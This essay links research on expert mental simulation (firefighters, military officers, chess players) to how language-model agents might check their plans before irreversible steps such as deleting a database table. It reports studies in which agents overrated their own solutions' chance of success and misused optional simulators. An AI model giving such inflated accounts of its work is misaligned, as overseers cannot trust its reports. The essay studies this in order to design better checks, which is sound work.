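# Mental simulation in expert decision-making and what it offers language-model agents that check their own plans

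## How experts test plans in their heads, and what an agent's self-check is

Mental simulation means imagining a sequence of events step by step to see how an action would turn out or how a situation arose. Experienced firefighters, pilots and military officers use it to test a plan when they lack the time or a safe way to try it. Much of what psychologists know about mental simulation comes from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes.

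A language-model agent that can edit files or delete a database also needs to test its plan before it acts, and often nothing but the agent itself is available to do the testing. Research on people offers methods for such a test and a fair number of warnings, but these don't automatically apply to machines.

### The study of decisions at work

Older theories of decision grew out of mathematics and game theory. In these theories, a person rates each of a fixed set of options against the same list of goals, weights the goals by importance and picks the option with the highest total. In the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly describe how this would work at a burning building. The commander would list the possible actions, such as sending crews to the basement or the roof, searching for residents and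 calling more companies. He would then score each action on lives saved, property preserved and danger to the crew, multiply each score by the weight of its goal, and add up the results.

Laboratory experiments in a second tradition, heuristics and biases, had already shown that people don't decide the way the formal models prescribe. But researchers in that tradition kept the models as their standard and recorded how far people fell short. By 1989, according to Klein (2008) in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, researchers knew fairly well how people did not make decisions, but they could say much less about how people did make them.

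The American military funded research into how experts make decisions. The Army Research Institute started a programme on decision making in 1985. The Navy became interested after the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988. In September 1989 the Army institute sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, organised by the psychologist Gary Klein's company, and researchers date the field from that meeting. More than thirty people attended, including Raanan Lipshitz, who counted nine models of real-world decisions that researchers had developed in parallel. According to Klein, the main point these models shared was that experienced people use what they have seen before to recognise what kind of situation they face, and the kind of situation suggests what to do.

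The people studied included naval commanders, jurors, nuclear plant operators, anaesthesiologists, airline pilots, nurses and highway engineers. In such jobs, problems are rarely well defined, facts change while people are still thinking, and goals conflict. These people often don't compare alternatives, so the field adopted a broader definition of a decision, based on commitment. As Klein explains it, people decide when they commit to one course of action although others were plausible, even if they never noticed or weighed the others. By this definition, an agent that issues a delete command has also made a decision, whether or not it wrote out any alternatives first.

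Researchers already disagreed about how far experts should be imitated. Some studies had found that experts in clinical psychology, college admissions and economic forecasting had little advantage in judgment, while studies of problem solving found large advantages. Orasanu and Connolly attribute the conflict to differences in the tasks. Experts do poorly when they must combine a lot of data into a probability, especially if they never learn the outcome, but do well when they must interpret ambiguous signs in a field whose causes they understand. For example, experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise the onset of a dangerous infection 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests confirmed it. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015), Klein distinguishes experience from expertise and agrees that intuition deserves trust only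 after repeated practice with reliable feedback.

Another weakness in the field's evidence is that much of it consists of experts' own accounts of hard cases. These accounts show what people believe they did, but they are weaker evidence of whether it helped. In *Taking Stock Of Naturalistic Decision Making*, Lipshitz, Klein and Orasanu (2001) themselves listed the quantity and rigour of the field's empirical research among its unsolved problems.

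### Imagining forward and imagining backward

Mental simulation has two uses. *Visualization of the Battlefield* (Ainslie, 1996), a report for the US Army, describes officers who start from present conditions and run events forward to evaluate a course of action, or backward to work out how those conditions came about.

An example of the forward kind comes from a forest fire. The staff in charge planned to move crews to and from the fire line along a certain road. One of them pointed out that a slight shift in the wind could bring the fire straight across it. The others saw the danger, closed the road and chose a less convenient one. Nobody compared the merits of the two roads. Klein uses the story in his chapter of the 1993 volume to show people testing one option, rejecting it and moving on to the next.

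*Naturalistic Decision Making*, a report for system designers (Klein, 1993), gives a clear example of the backward kind from the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian F-4 fighters circled closer and closer to an American cruiser, and the lead plane locked its fire-control radar onto one of the American ships. The rules would have justified firing, but the cruiser's commander tried to imagine that the pilots meant to attack and could not imagine a plausible attack that fit what he saw. He reasoned that attackers would not fly in plain view, or leave their radars on while pointing away from the target. He could explain everything he had seen if the pilots only wanted to harass him. He held fire but set a minimum distance in case he was wrong, and the fighters eventually left.

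The same reasoning can go badly. An Israeli general once watched an aircraft that seemed to prepare to land and then flee west. The general could not imagine an honest pilot doing that, concluded that the flight was not legitimate, and decided to force the plane down. It was a Libyan airliner. Klein found it hard to name a better strategy even with hindsight, and he may be right, but the general treated a failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that there was none.

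Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which he and two colleagues developed from interviews with fire commanders in the mid-1980s, combines recognition with imagination. An expert first recognises the situation as a typical one of some kind. Recognition provides the cues that matter, goals worth pursuing, a typical action, and expectancies, which are what the expert expects to happen next if this reading of the situation is correct. In the simplest case, the expert then acts. If a test is needed and time allows, the expert first imagines carrying out the action in this particular place. The expert goes ahead if the action works in imagination, adjusts it if it nearly works, and moves to the next most typical action if it fails. If an expectancy turns out to be false, the expert reassesses the situation. The expert accepts the first workable option rather than searching for the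 best one, and the model predicts that the first option experienced people consider is usually good enough.

In a later technique, the premortem, people are told that their plan has already failed and are asked to explain why. It relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened.

### What an agent is, and when it can check itself

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools and feeds the results back, repeating this until the task is complete.

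An agent's plan is therefore usually text. It may be a numbered list covering the whole job, a script ready to run, or only the next command with a sentence of justification. An invented example shows the first form. A firm asks an agent to copy its customer records to a new database table, point the billing program at the new table, and delete the old one. The agent writes:

1. Create a new table with the same columns.
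2. Copy every customer record into it.
3. Change the billing program's settings so that it reads the new table.
4. Delete the old table.

The firm can undo the first three steps. It cannot undo the fourth without a backup.

A self-check is any step in which an agent examines its own plan or work before continuing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, distinguishes three points for verification, and a self-check can happen at any of them.

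Before acting, the agent can go through all four lines while mistakes still have no consequences. This requires a complete plan, which an agent that makes up its steps as it goes doesn't have. At this stage the agent can also try a self-simulation, a prediction of what the environment would show after an action it is considering. For example, it might predict that both tables will hold the same number of rows after step 2. This is the closest an agent comes to an expert's mental simulation. The predicted count also serves as an expectancy. If the real count is lower, the agent has misread something.

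While working, the agent can check each command just before issuing it, using the latest results. This suits plans that change along the way, but a check on step 3 cannot cover step 4 if the agent has not yet written it.

After the work, the agent can run tests, inspect files or query the database. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, separates three things that can go wrong. The agent may never check its finished solution, the check may give a wrong verdict or none, or the agent may fail to recover from an error that the check found. For the old customer table, any check after step 4 is too late. Between steps 3 and 4, the agent can check real results while the old records still exist, so the timing of a check relative to the irreversible step matters more than whether it comes before or after the work.

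Some checks can be done by a validator, a program outside the model that tests whether an action or plan obeys the rules of its environment. A validator could reject a command that names a missing column, but it would pass all four lines above. Suppose the firm's monthly refund program also reads the old table. Every step of the plan finishes without an error message, and three weeks later the refunds stop. This is a latent failure, a mistake that lets every step run cleanly and does its damage later. To catch it in advance, someone or something has to find out what else depends on the table.

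### Reading an agent's stated chance of success

Many self-checks end in a number, such as "85 per cent likely to work". Two properties of such numbers are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated chances of success match the actual rate of success. Discrimination is how well they separate the plans that will succeed from those that will fail. Take four invented plans, of which two succeed:

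| | Plans that succeed | Plans that fail | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 90%, 70% | 80%, 60% | 75% | 50% | 3 of 4 pairs |
| All lowered by 25 points | 65%, 45% | 55%, 35% | 50% | 50% | 3 of 4 pairs |

The lowered estimates match the facts on average, so calibration has improved, but the ranking of the plans is unchanged. If the firm goes ahead with any plan rated above 50 per cent, it holds back two plans using the lowered estimates and none using the originals, but one of those two was sound. The firm would have held back the same two plans if it had kept the original estimates and raised the cut-off to 75 per cent.

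The last column is a small version of the AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on 100 programming tasks. They collected estimates before, during and after the work, always from the same underlying model that did the work. When GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, reviewed its finished solutions, it put their chance of success at 73 per cent on average, but only 35 per cent succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.58, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the score for random guessing. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate could correct the average, but it would not make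 the estimates any better at separating good solutions from bad ones, which is what matters for finding a bad plan.

### Three questions for borrowing a method

A method that helps people does so by making up for something people do badly. Before building it into an agent, a designer can put three questions to it:

1. What human weakness does the method address?
2. Do agents share that weakness?
3. Has anyone tested the method on agents against a fair control?

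The second question is hard because an agent can behave like an expert for different reasons. A fire commander settles for the first workable option because the fire grows while he thinks. An agent that can draft ten plans in a minute has less reason to settle for the first. The commander's first idea also tends to be good because he has learned from years of fires which ideas work. An agent's first plan draws on its training, which may include thousands of database migrations but nothing about this firm's refund program.

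Third, almost any extra check gives an agent more time to look, which may help by itself. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewer told to hunt for bugs took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary reviewer. A fair comparison keeps the model, information and effort roughly equal and changes only the method. For the customer table, that means running the same agent many times with the same step limit, using the borrowed method in half the runs and a plain instruction to review the plan in the other half. The tester then counts how often each version discovers the refund program before step 4, and how often each halts a safe migration.

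## Deciding whether a plan needs checking

Experienced fire commanders act on most of their decisions without testing them first. The main evidence is a set of interviews from 1985, which also led to the RPD model. This finding depends heavily on how the researchers ran the interviews and what they counted as a decision.

### What the commanders described

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The officers had at least 12 years of experience, and 23 on average. Each described from beginning to end a fire or rescue that had challenged him as a commander. The interviewers then went back over it with a timeline and asked what he had known at each point and what else he could have done. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points.

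At 127 of the 156 decision points (81 per cent), the commander recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action, without being aware of an alternative. At 18 points, just under 12 per cent, he consciously compared options, usually on a single consideration such as speed or safety. At the remaining 11, the situation was unfamiliar and he had to work out a way of handling it. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had guessed that commanders in a hurry would still compare options, but only two instead of many, and they had considered this a radical idea.

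One fire was quite different. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter at a pumping station, and crews from six small towns, none of whom had seen anything like it, needed a week to contain the blaze. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there, against 117 of 134 at all the other incidents. The chiefs argued over their options in groups, took the third day off to plan, and finally called in consultants. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training, gives only the figure of 117 out of 134 and treats the long fire as untypical and not very relevant to training. But it is probably the most useful fire in the set for someone designing a check, because the chiefs knew they didn't recognise the situation, and they slowed down to compare options and get outside advice.

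Klein and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of their method. The officers spoke from memory, and about a third of the incidents were more than three years old. Officers rarely thought they had decided anything, so the researchers had to infer most of the decision points. The researchers counted one wherever they could name at least two possible actions, even if only a novice would have considered the second. This definition favours a high rate of recognition, since it includes moments when the commander saw nothing to decide. Colleagues reviewed each other's coding, but nobody measured how often independent coders agreed. The researchers presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

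Commanders reported that they made most of their recognition-based decisions immediately, without consciously evaluating the action. Deliberately testing a single plan, which a designer would want to borrow, was therefore the exception, even though the commanders' job seems to call for it.

The share of recognition falls when researchers leave out routine decisions. In the 1993 volume by Klein and colleagues, Klein collected the rates from several groups:

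| Group | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, 1985 study, routine decisions included | 156 | 80% |
| Fire commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% |
| Fire commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% |
| Commanders at forest fires | 110 | 51% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |

The coding was strict, since any sign that a person had compared two options, even briefly, counted against recognition. In one test, separate coders agreed 87 to 94 per cent of the time. For difficult decisions, experienced people seem to rely on recognition a little more than half the time, well short of the 80 per cent from the first study. The engineers relied on recognition for most of their hard cases even though they were under no time pressure, so hurry can't be the only reason people don't compare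 options.

### Three paths from recognition to action

In the RPD model, a decision-maker who recognises a situation knows which cues to watch, what to expect, which goals to pursue and what action is typical. For example, a commander at a fire in a four-storey apartment building saw no smoke at the front, then found flames in the laundry chute at the back. He recognised a fire in a vertical shaft that had just started. The cue to watch was how far up the shaft the fire had climbed. He expected his crews to get above it in time, his goal was to put it out, and the typical action was to send hoses to the first and second floors.

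He gave the order straight away. This is the simplest path through the model, in which the decision-maker matches the situation to a known type and acts without first simulating the action mentally.

His crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. Back at the front of the building, he saw smoke coming from under the roof. An expectancy had failed, so he had to work out what was happening before he could choose an action. He pictured the fire running up the chute to the top floor and along the corridor towards the street. His goal then became search and rescue, and he called for a second unit. The front stairs, which hadn't mattered before, became the residents' way out. Klein later made this kind of diagnosis a separate path in the model, for when the situation is unclear or events contradict the expert's first reading.

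On the remaining path, the expert understands the situation but doubts the action. One commander in the 1985 study arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign, with two of his crew holding her. The standard rescue harness fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, then could not think of a simple enough way to adapt it. Finally he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind, and sent for one. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

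The belt was made for firefighters in thick coats and was too big for the woman, who slipped through it into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that he could have secured her with a plain rope. He had checked how the belt would go on but not whether it would hold her, and testing options one at a time could not have led him to the rope because he had never thought of it.

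According to Klein and colleagues, a commander acts at once if the situation closely matches a known type. If something about the case makes the typical action questionable, he first simulates it mentally, provided there is time. If there isn't time, he goes with the first option. An advantage of considering options in sequence is that he always has one ready.

These conditions don't include high stakes, which don't seem to have led commanders to stop and compare options. The researchers rated 39 of the 156 decision points as involving a threat to life at that moment. Commanders handled 37 of those by recognition and none by comparing options. Acting without comparing options makes sense in a burning building, where a delay can kill someone, but it is a poor rule for an agent about to delete a database table, because waiting a minute usually does the firm no harm.

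### Doubts about the model

Commanders may have compared options without noticing. Klein and colleagues knew that psychologists had already shown people are often wrong about their own mental processes. They answered that they had asked commanders what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply why they acted. They had also probed for comparisons first, and accepted another account only when commanders insisted they had made none. Klein added in his 1993 chapter that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof lies with those who believe in the hidden comparison.

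He has a point about the burden of proof, but even with his answer, the evidence supports the model better as a description of what experts report than of what their minds do. This matters little to a designer, because nobody could copy a comparison that even the expert can't detect.

Jason Collins raised a more important doubt in his 2019 review, *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*. He thought Klein's best-known book described well how experts decide but left open how good their decisions are. The 1985 study can't settle this, because its researchers studied how commanders decided and did not grade the results.

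The answer also depends on the standard of comparison. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain that researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and measure others against the best of them. Researchers on heuristics and biases, a tradition Kahneman helped found, prefer to compare a professional with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. A professional can outperform every colleague and still do worse than the formula. In nearly all of about 20 early comparisons, most of them involving clinical psychologists, simple statistical rules predicted outcomes better than the professionals did.

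Defenders of the RPD model reply that laboratory experiments on bias often give novices unfamiliar problems. ShadowBox Training makes this argument and says that mental shortcuts need experience to work well. Many experiments fit this description, but Kahneman and Klein call it a caricature to say that biases appear only in the laboratory. They point to courtrooms and property sales, where an irrelevant starting number pulls people's estimates towards it.

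### Whether the first idea is good enough

According to the model, an expert's first option will usually be workable. A related, stronger claim is that the first option is better than later ones. Researchers can test this claim in chess, because strong players and computer programs can grade every move.

In a 2022 experiment, 34 chess players ranging from club level to grandmaster looked at four positions. For each one, they quickly gave a first move, listed other candidates and then chose the best. They listed about three moves on average and often chose their first. The quality of the moves fell from the first to the second to the third. Time pressure did not reduce the quality of the grandmasters' moves.

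In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker than those in the earlier study's upper groups. The players had 15 seconds to give a first move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to choose one. They chose their first move only 37 per cent of the time. First moves scored slightly higher than later ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Raab and colleagues conclude that trusting the first idea reliably helps only at higher levels of skill.

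Their data do not fit that conclusion neatly. They predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but players with higher ratings in fast chess listed more in all four positions. Four positions is also a small sample, particularly since one has six good moves and another arguably fits both of the study's categories.

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) used chess software to compare the move players preferred when they started thinking with the move they preferred at the end. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly with extra thought, on easy and hard problems alike. This is consistent with Klein's more limited claim that the first option tends to be good enough to act on, but it weakens any argument that experts gain nothing by checking. Fire commanders forgo that gain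 because they have to act before the fire spreads further.

### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein had disagreed about intuition for years, but when they wrote their 2009 article together, they found that they agreed on most of it. In their view, a person's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Fires and sick infants offer such cues, but share prices mostly don't, because prices would already reflect any public information that could predict them. An environment can be regular even if its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular in this sense, since skilled players learn to find good bets even though they lose many of them.

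In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Kahneman and Klein also warn against judging an intuition by how sure it feels. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is unreliable, and they can't tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy, or "fractionated". An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. So it is safer to assess a person's skill at a particular kind of judgment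 than their expertise in general.

The same questions apply to each step of an agent's plan. In the customer-table example from the previous section, there is little reason to distrust the agent's first two steps, because database software is a very regular environment. The refund program is different because the agent's training can't have covered it. If the refunds stop three weeks after the agent finishes, it won't learn much from experience either, because it will have seen only a job that ran without errors. The agent's stated confidence can't replace these questions, since the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested overrated their own work by a wide margin.

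Klein wrote in his 1993 volume with colleagues that people rely on analysis rather than recognition when the data are abstract and consist of letters and numbers, when a problem has many combinations, or when they must justify their choice to others. A database migration fits these conditions better than a house fire does. Even someone who fully accepts the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model therefore has little reason to let an agent carry out its first migration plan without checking it.

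The claim about first options also needs adapting before it can apply to a language model. If a program sends a model the same prompt ten times, the model draws all ten plans from the same distribution, so the first is on average no better than the tenth. Order can matter only if the model lists several plans in one answer, because it then conditions each new plan on the earlier ones. A designer could repeat the chess experiment in this form by having an agent list five plans for each of many tasks, running all five in disposable copies of the environment, and comparing success rates by position in the list. If the first plan clearly succeeds more often than the rest, there is little point in asking for more. If all five do about equally well, taking the first is arbitrary, and the designer needs another way to choose.

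### Agents with a simulator to hand

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check at the right moments when the choice is their own. They gave nine image-reading models a simulator, or "world model", as an optional tool. Before making a move, the agent could try it in the simulator, see the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment.

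The agents worked on four interactive tasks: crossing a grid without falling through the ice, finding a target in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. This makes the test easier than one that uses self-simulation, where the model has to make the predictions itself.

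| Model | Runs with at least one simulator call | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
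| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Access to accurate predictions made six of the nine models perform worse. How often a model used the simulator had little to do with how much help it needed. The weakest model rarely used it, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every run and had the largest drop in performance. In a second set of tests, the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show what a scene would look like after a change. GPT-5 never used the generator, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

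GPT-5 improved noticeably on two of the interactive tasks, from 77 to 89 per cent in the ice-crossing task and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban. These are also the two tasks where one bad move can ruin a run, since a fall ends the crossing and a box stuck in a corner stays there. But the numbers are too small to conclude that GPT-5 used the simulator where mistakes were permanent. The published rates are consistent with 64 runs per puzzle, which would make the Sokoban gain about five games.

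Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the cases by why simulation had helped or hurt. In the interactive tasks, agents often replanned after each simulated result without making progress. Others misread the simulator's output or lost track of the task. On the picture questions, agents would make vague requests, get ambiguous images back and end up more confused. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, the simulator could still produce a plausible scene that fitted it, and the agent then kept the wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest that the agent should instead make several guesses, simulate each one, and keep the one whose predicted signs best match what it observes.

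Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often. The extra calls may not have caused the lower success rate, because an agent that is already stuck has more reason to keep calling the simulator.

In a third condition, the researchers told agents to simulate every action before taking it. Average success fell on all four tasks, and by more than it had with the optional simulator. Part of this drop may come from how the experiment counted steps. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, simulated and real moves count toward the same limit, so an agent that simulates every action would have only about half as many real moves to reach the goal. A fairer test would leave the number of real moves unchanged and count simulated moves separately.

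The study left out Anthropic's and Google's models, and newer systems have replaced the ones it tested, so the exact rates are out of date. It still gives designers good reason not to assume that an agent with a way to check its plans will use it at the right times. The researchers propose either a separate component that decides when to simulate or training that rewards useful simulator calls and penalises repeated ones, but they tested neither.

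### What should set off a check

A fire commander tests an action when something doesn't seem to fit and there is time. An agent usually has the time, but it is much less clear that it can reliably tell when something doesn't fit, and the simulator study gives little reason to think it can. That is an argument for putting some of the triggers for checking in the harness, the ordinary code around the model, where they work regardless of how confident the model is.

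Irreversibility is the obvious reason to require a check. The harness could hold any command that deletes data, sends a message or moves money until the agent has checked its plan. Forcing an agent to simulate every action has given poor results, but this rule is so different that those results are not evidence for or against it. Qian and colleagues illustrate their method with a trapped agent choosing between two irreversible ways out of a room, but they did not report whether simulation helped more before irreversible moves than before others. A designer could test the rule by comparing three versions of the same agent under the same limit on real actions: one that never checks, one that checks when it chooses to, and one whose harness requires a check before irreversible commands.

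A list of dangerous commands will miss some cases. Step 3 of the migration plan changes the billing program's settings, which the firm can change back in a minute. But if the copying in step 2 was incomplete and the billing program runs overnight, customers will receive wrong invoices that the firm can't unsend. The harness has to account for a command's later effects as well as whether someone can reverse the command itself. Sometimes it is better to change the plan. If the agent renames the old table and the firm keeps it for a few months, the firm can repair the damage from a missed dependency, so less depends on the check before that step.

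Failed expectancies are a second useful trigger, and the harness can detect some of them without relying on the model's judgment. If the agent predicted 40,000 rows in the new table and the database reports 39,200, ordinary code can detect the difference and stop the run, much as the commander at the apartment fire reconsidered on hearing that the flames had passed the second floor. This works only if the agent wrote down a specific prediction beforehand. If it had predicted only that "the copy will succeed", the missing rows would not have triggered a check, because the copy did finish.

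A third trigger would be a step that depends on facts the agent has not looked up about the system it is working on. Deleting the old table is safe only if nothing else reads it, and an outsider can check the agent's command log to see whether it searched for other programs that do. This trigger is harder to automate than a list of commands, because someone first has to work out which facts each kind of step depends on. But the result can be verified, whereas asking "are you sure?" only produces another estimate from the same model.

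All of these triggers only make the agent stop. If it then checks only whether the delete command will run, it will correctly answer yes, and the refunds will still fail three weeks later.

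## Running the plan forward one step at a time

An agent that stops to check its plan has to look further ahead than the next command. Experts do this by mental simulation, and Klein and his colleague Beth Crandall described how experts build these simulations. In 2026, researchers tried a similar procedure on language models that planned meals in a simulated kitchen. The procedure helped, but for the most damaging mistakes it was only slightly better than an ordinary review.

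### How an expert builds a simulation

In 1985, researchers interviewed fire commanders, including one who had been called to a car crash. The driver lay unconscious inside and none of the doors would open. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The commander noticed that the roof supports had snapped and realised that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds imagining the angle of the lift, how they would turn the driver, and where they would use a sled to support the driver's back. The plan worked in his head, so he ran through it at least once more and then gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

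The commander began with the car as it was, with its broken supports and jammed doors. He kept only what mattered to the lift, mainly the roof, the driver's body and the sled, and imagined them going through a series of changes until the driver was out. In *Sources of Power*, Klein says that people first assemble the sequence of changes that leads from one state to the next, then evaluate it for coherence, applicability and completeness. People also feel optimistic or worried about the sequence as a whole, and chess masters often feel this way about a line of play before they have studied it move by move.

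Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009) describe much the same structure in reasoning about physical systems. A person starts with a mental representation of the system, applies a series of mental operations to it, and ends with an altered representation. Their example is Galileo, who imagined two rocks of different weights falling while tied together and worked out that both would fall at the same rate.

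After judging the sequence, the expert accepts the plan, repairs it or drops it. In *Strategies of Decision Making*, Klein (1989) considers the chance to repair a plan an advantage over formal comparison of options. Someone who has scored several options against a list of goals has to start scoring again after changing one, but someone running a simulation can change a step and continue.

Experts don't always simulate a plan step by step. According to Klein, officers on the Navy's Aegis cruisers who were judging a single course of action most often just checked whether it had the properties they needed. This takes less effort than a simulation, but it can miss a flaw in how the steps fit together.

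### A plan that failed in imagination

Klein's 1989 article describes a flaw of this kind. During a five-hour exercise, the planning staff of an army brigade had to delay an enemy advance. The operations officer picked a spot in a wood where the road narrowed. The staff would blow a crater in the road, mine the ground on both sides, and direct artillery at the enemy column as it slowed to find a way round.

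As the staff discussed the plan, someone objected that forward observers could not direct artillery fire there. Without artillery, the mines would do no good. Someone else suggested a different type of mine that can be scattered over an area, but another person pointed out that those work only in the open. The operations officer then considered open ground, saw that it would suit the artillery too, and moved the ambush there.

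The crater and the mines each made sense alone. The plan broke down between the column slowing and the guns firing, so the staff could find the flaw only by following events in order. The failed repair also helped, because the reason the scatterable mines wouldn't work in the wood suggested using open ground instead.

This was an exercise, so nobody learned whether the second site would have stopped a real enemy. The objections came from several people with different knowledge, and an agent checking its own plan has no such group to draw on. But the checking was fast. The staff made 27 decisions in the five hours, and Klein estimates that they spent more than five minutes on perhaps two of them.

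### Three moving parts and six steps

These simulations are usually small, with a limit of three moving parts and six steps, according to a passage from Klein's book that a reader posted on Bookmate. A moving part is something that can change during the simulation, such as the enemy column, the mines or the artillery in the brigade's plan.

The numbers are more precise than the evidence supports. Collins notes in his review that the book relies on interviews and observation, which the researchers coded for patterns, and has no experiments. People interviewed about a simulation describe it afterwards and may not mention every part. Klein attributes the limit to working memory, which can hold only a small amount of information at once. That makes a limit of roughly this size plausible, but it doesn't show that a simulation with four parts or eight steps will fail.

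People can work around this limit. An expert can treat several changes as a single step. For example, a fire commander can think "get a hose to the second floor" without picturing every turn of the stairs. People can also write the steps down or draw a diagram. Even so, Klein found that they have trouble simulating many interacting parts, and that they may be unable to build a simulation at all without enough background knowledge.

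The simulation can include only a few parts, so its result depends heavily on which ones the expert picks. The commander at the highway overpass, for example, left out how well the ladder belt would fit.

Choosing the right parts for a simulation can reveal that a plan would cause harm even if it worked as intended. During the 1988 encounter with the two Iranian fighters, according to Klein, an officer on the American side considered firing chaff, a cloud of material that draws missiles away from a ship. He imagined doing this and realised that his ship lay between the fighters and the flagship it was protecting. Chaff that drew a missile away from his own ship could send it towards the flagship, so he rejected the plan. He would have missed this problem if he had simulated only his own ship and the missile.

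### Failures that give no error message

The chaff plan contained a latent failure. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often language models write such plans by giving six models 100 cooking tasks and running the resulting plans in a rule-based kitchen simulator.

The simulator covers 77 actions and 262 objects, which the researchers drew from online recipes and checked by hand. Each action has conditions that must hold first and effects on the kitchen. For example, the cook can hold only one object at a time and has to open the fridge before taking anything out. A task needs about 27 actions on average and involves about 32 objects. The models received the full list of rules and objects, and wrote each plan in full before the simulator ran it.

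An immediate failure occurs when the kitchen's rules forbid an action at that point, as when a plan has the cook chop an onion before picking up the knife. In a real system, this would usually produce an error message. A latent failure breaks no such rule. If a plan leaves out the baking powder, the cook can still mix and bake the cake, but it won't rise.

Some latent failures are easy to fix, such as forgetting to salt a soup, but others are irreversible. If a cook cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables, washing the board afterwards won't make the salad safe. The simulator detects this because it tracks contamination as it spreads from one object to another. When the plan ends, the simulator checks the kitchen for contaminated or uncooked food and for appliances left on.

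Without any extra check, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, writing 17 error-free plans out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11. The other three models, whose weights anyone can download, wrote at most one each. Depending on the model, between 29 and 56 of the 100 plans had at least one latent failure.

The models are probably better at cooking than these rates suggest. The most common immediate failures came from not tracking the cook's body, such as having the cook reach for an egg while still holding a bowl, which a human cook would put down without being told. The latent failures are harder to excuse. Most often, the models failed to track contamination spreading by contact. They also skipped steps that recipes leave unstated, such as washing dirty eggs, or left the oven on after serving the dish.

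### Reviewing the whole plan or predicting each step

Lu and colleagues then tried two kinds of self-check, both without feedback from the simulator. In the first, an existing method called Self-Refine, the model wrote a plan, got it back with a checklist, and corrected it once. The checklist covered the state of the kitchen, the conditions for each action, food safety, appliances and missing steps.

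The researchers' own method, counterfactual foresight, is a form of self-simulation. Before committing to each action, the model had to work out what the cook was holding, which containers were open, whether the action was possible, what it would change, and whether it would create a hazard. If it found a problem, it had to revise the action before going on.

| Model | All failures per plan: no check | After review | With prediction | Latent failures per plan: no check | After review | With prediction |
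|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
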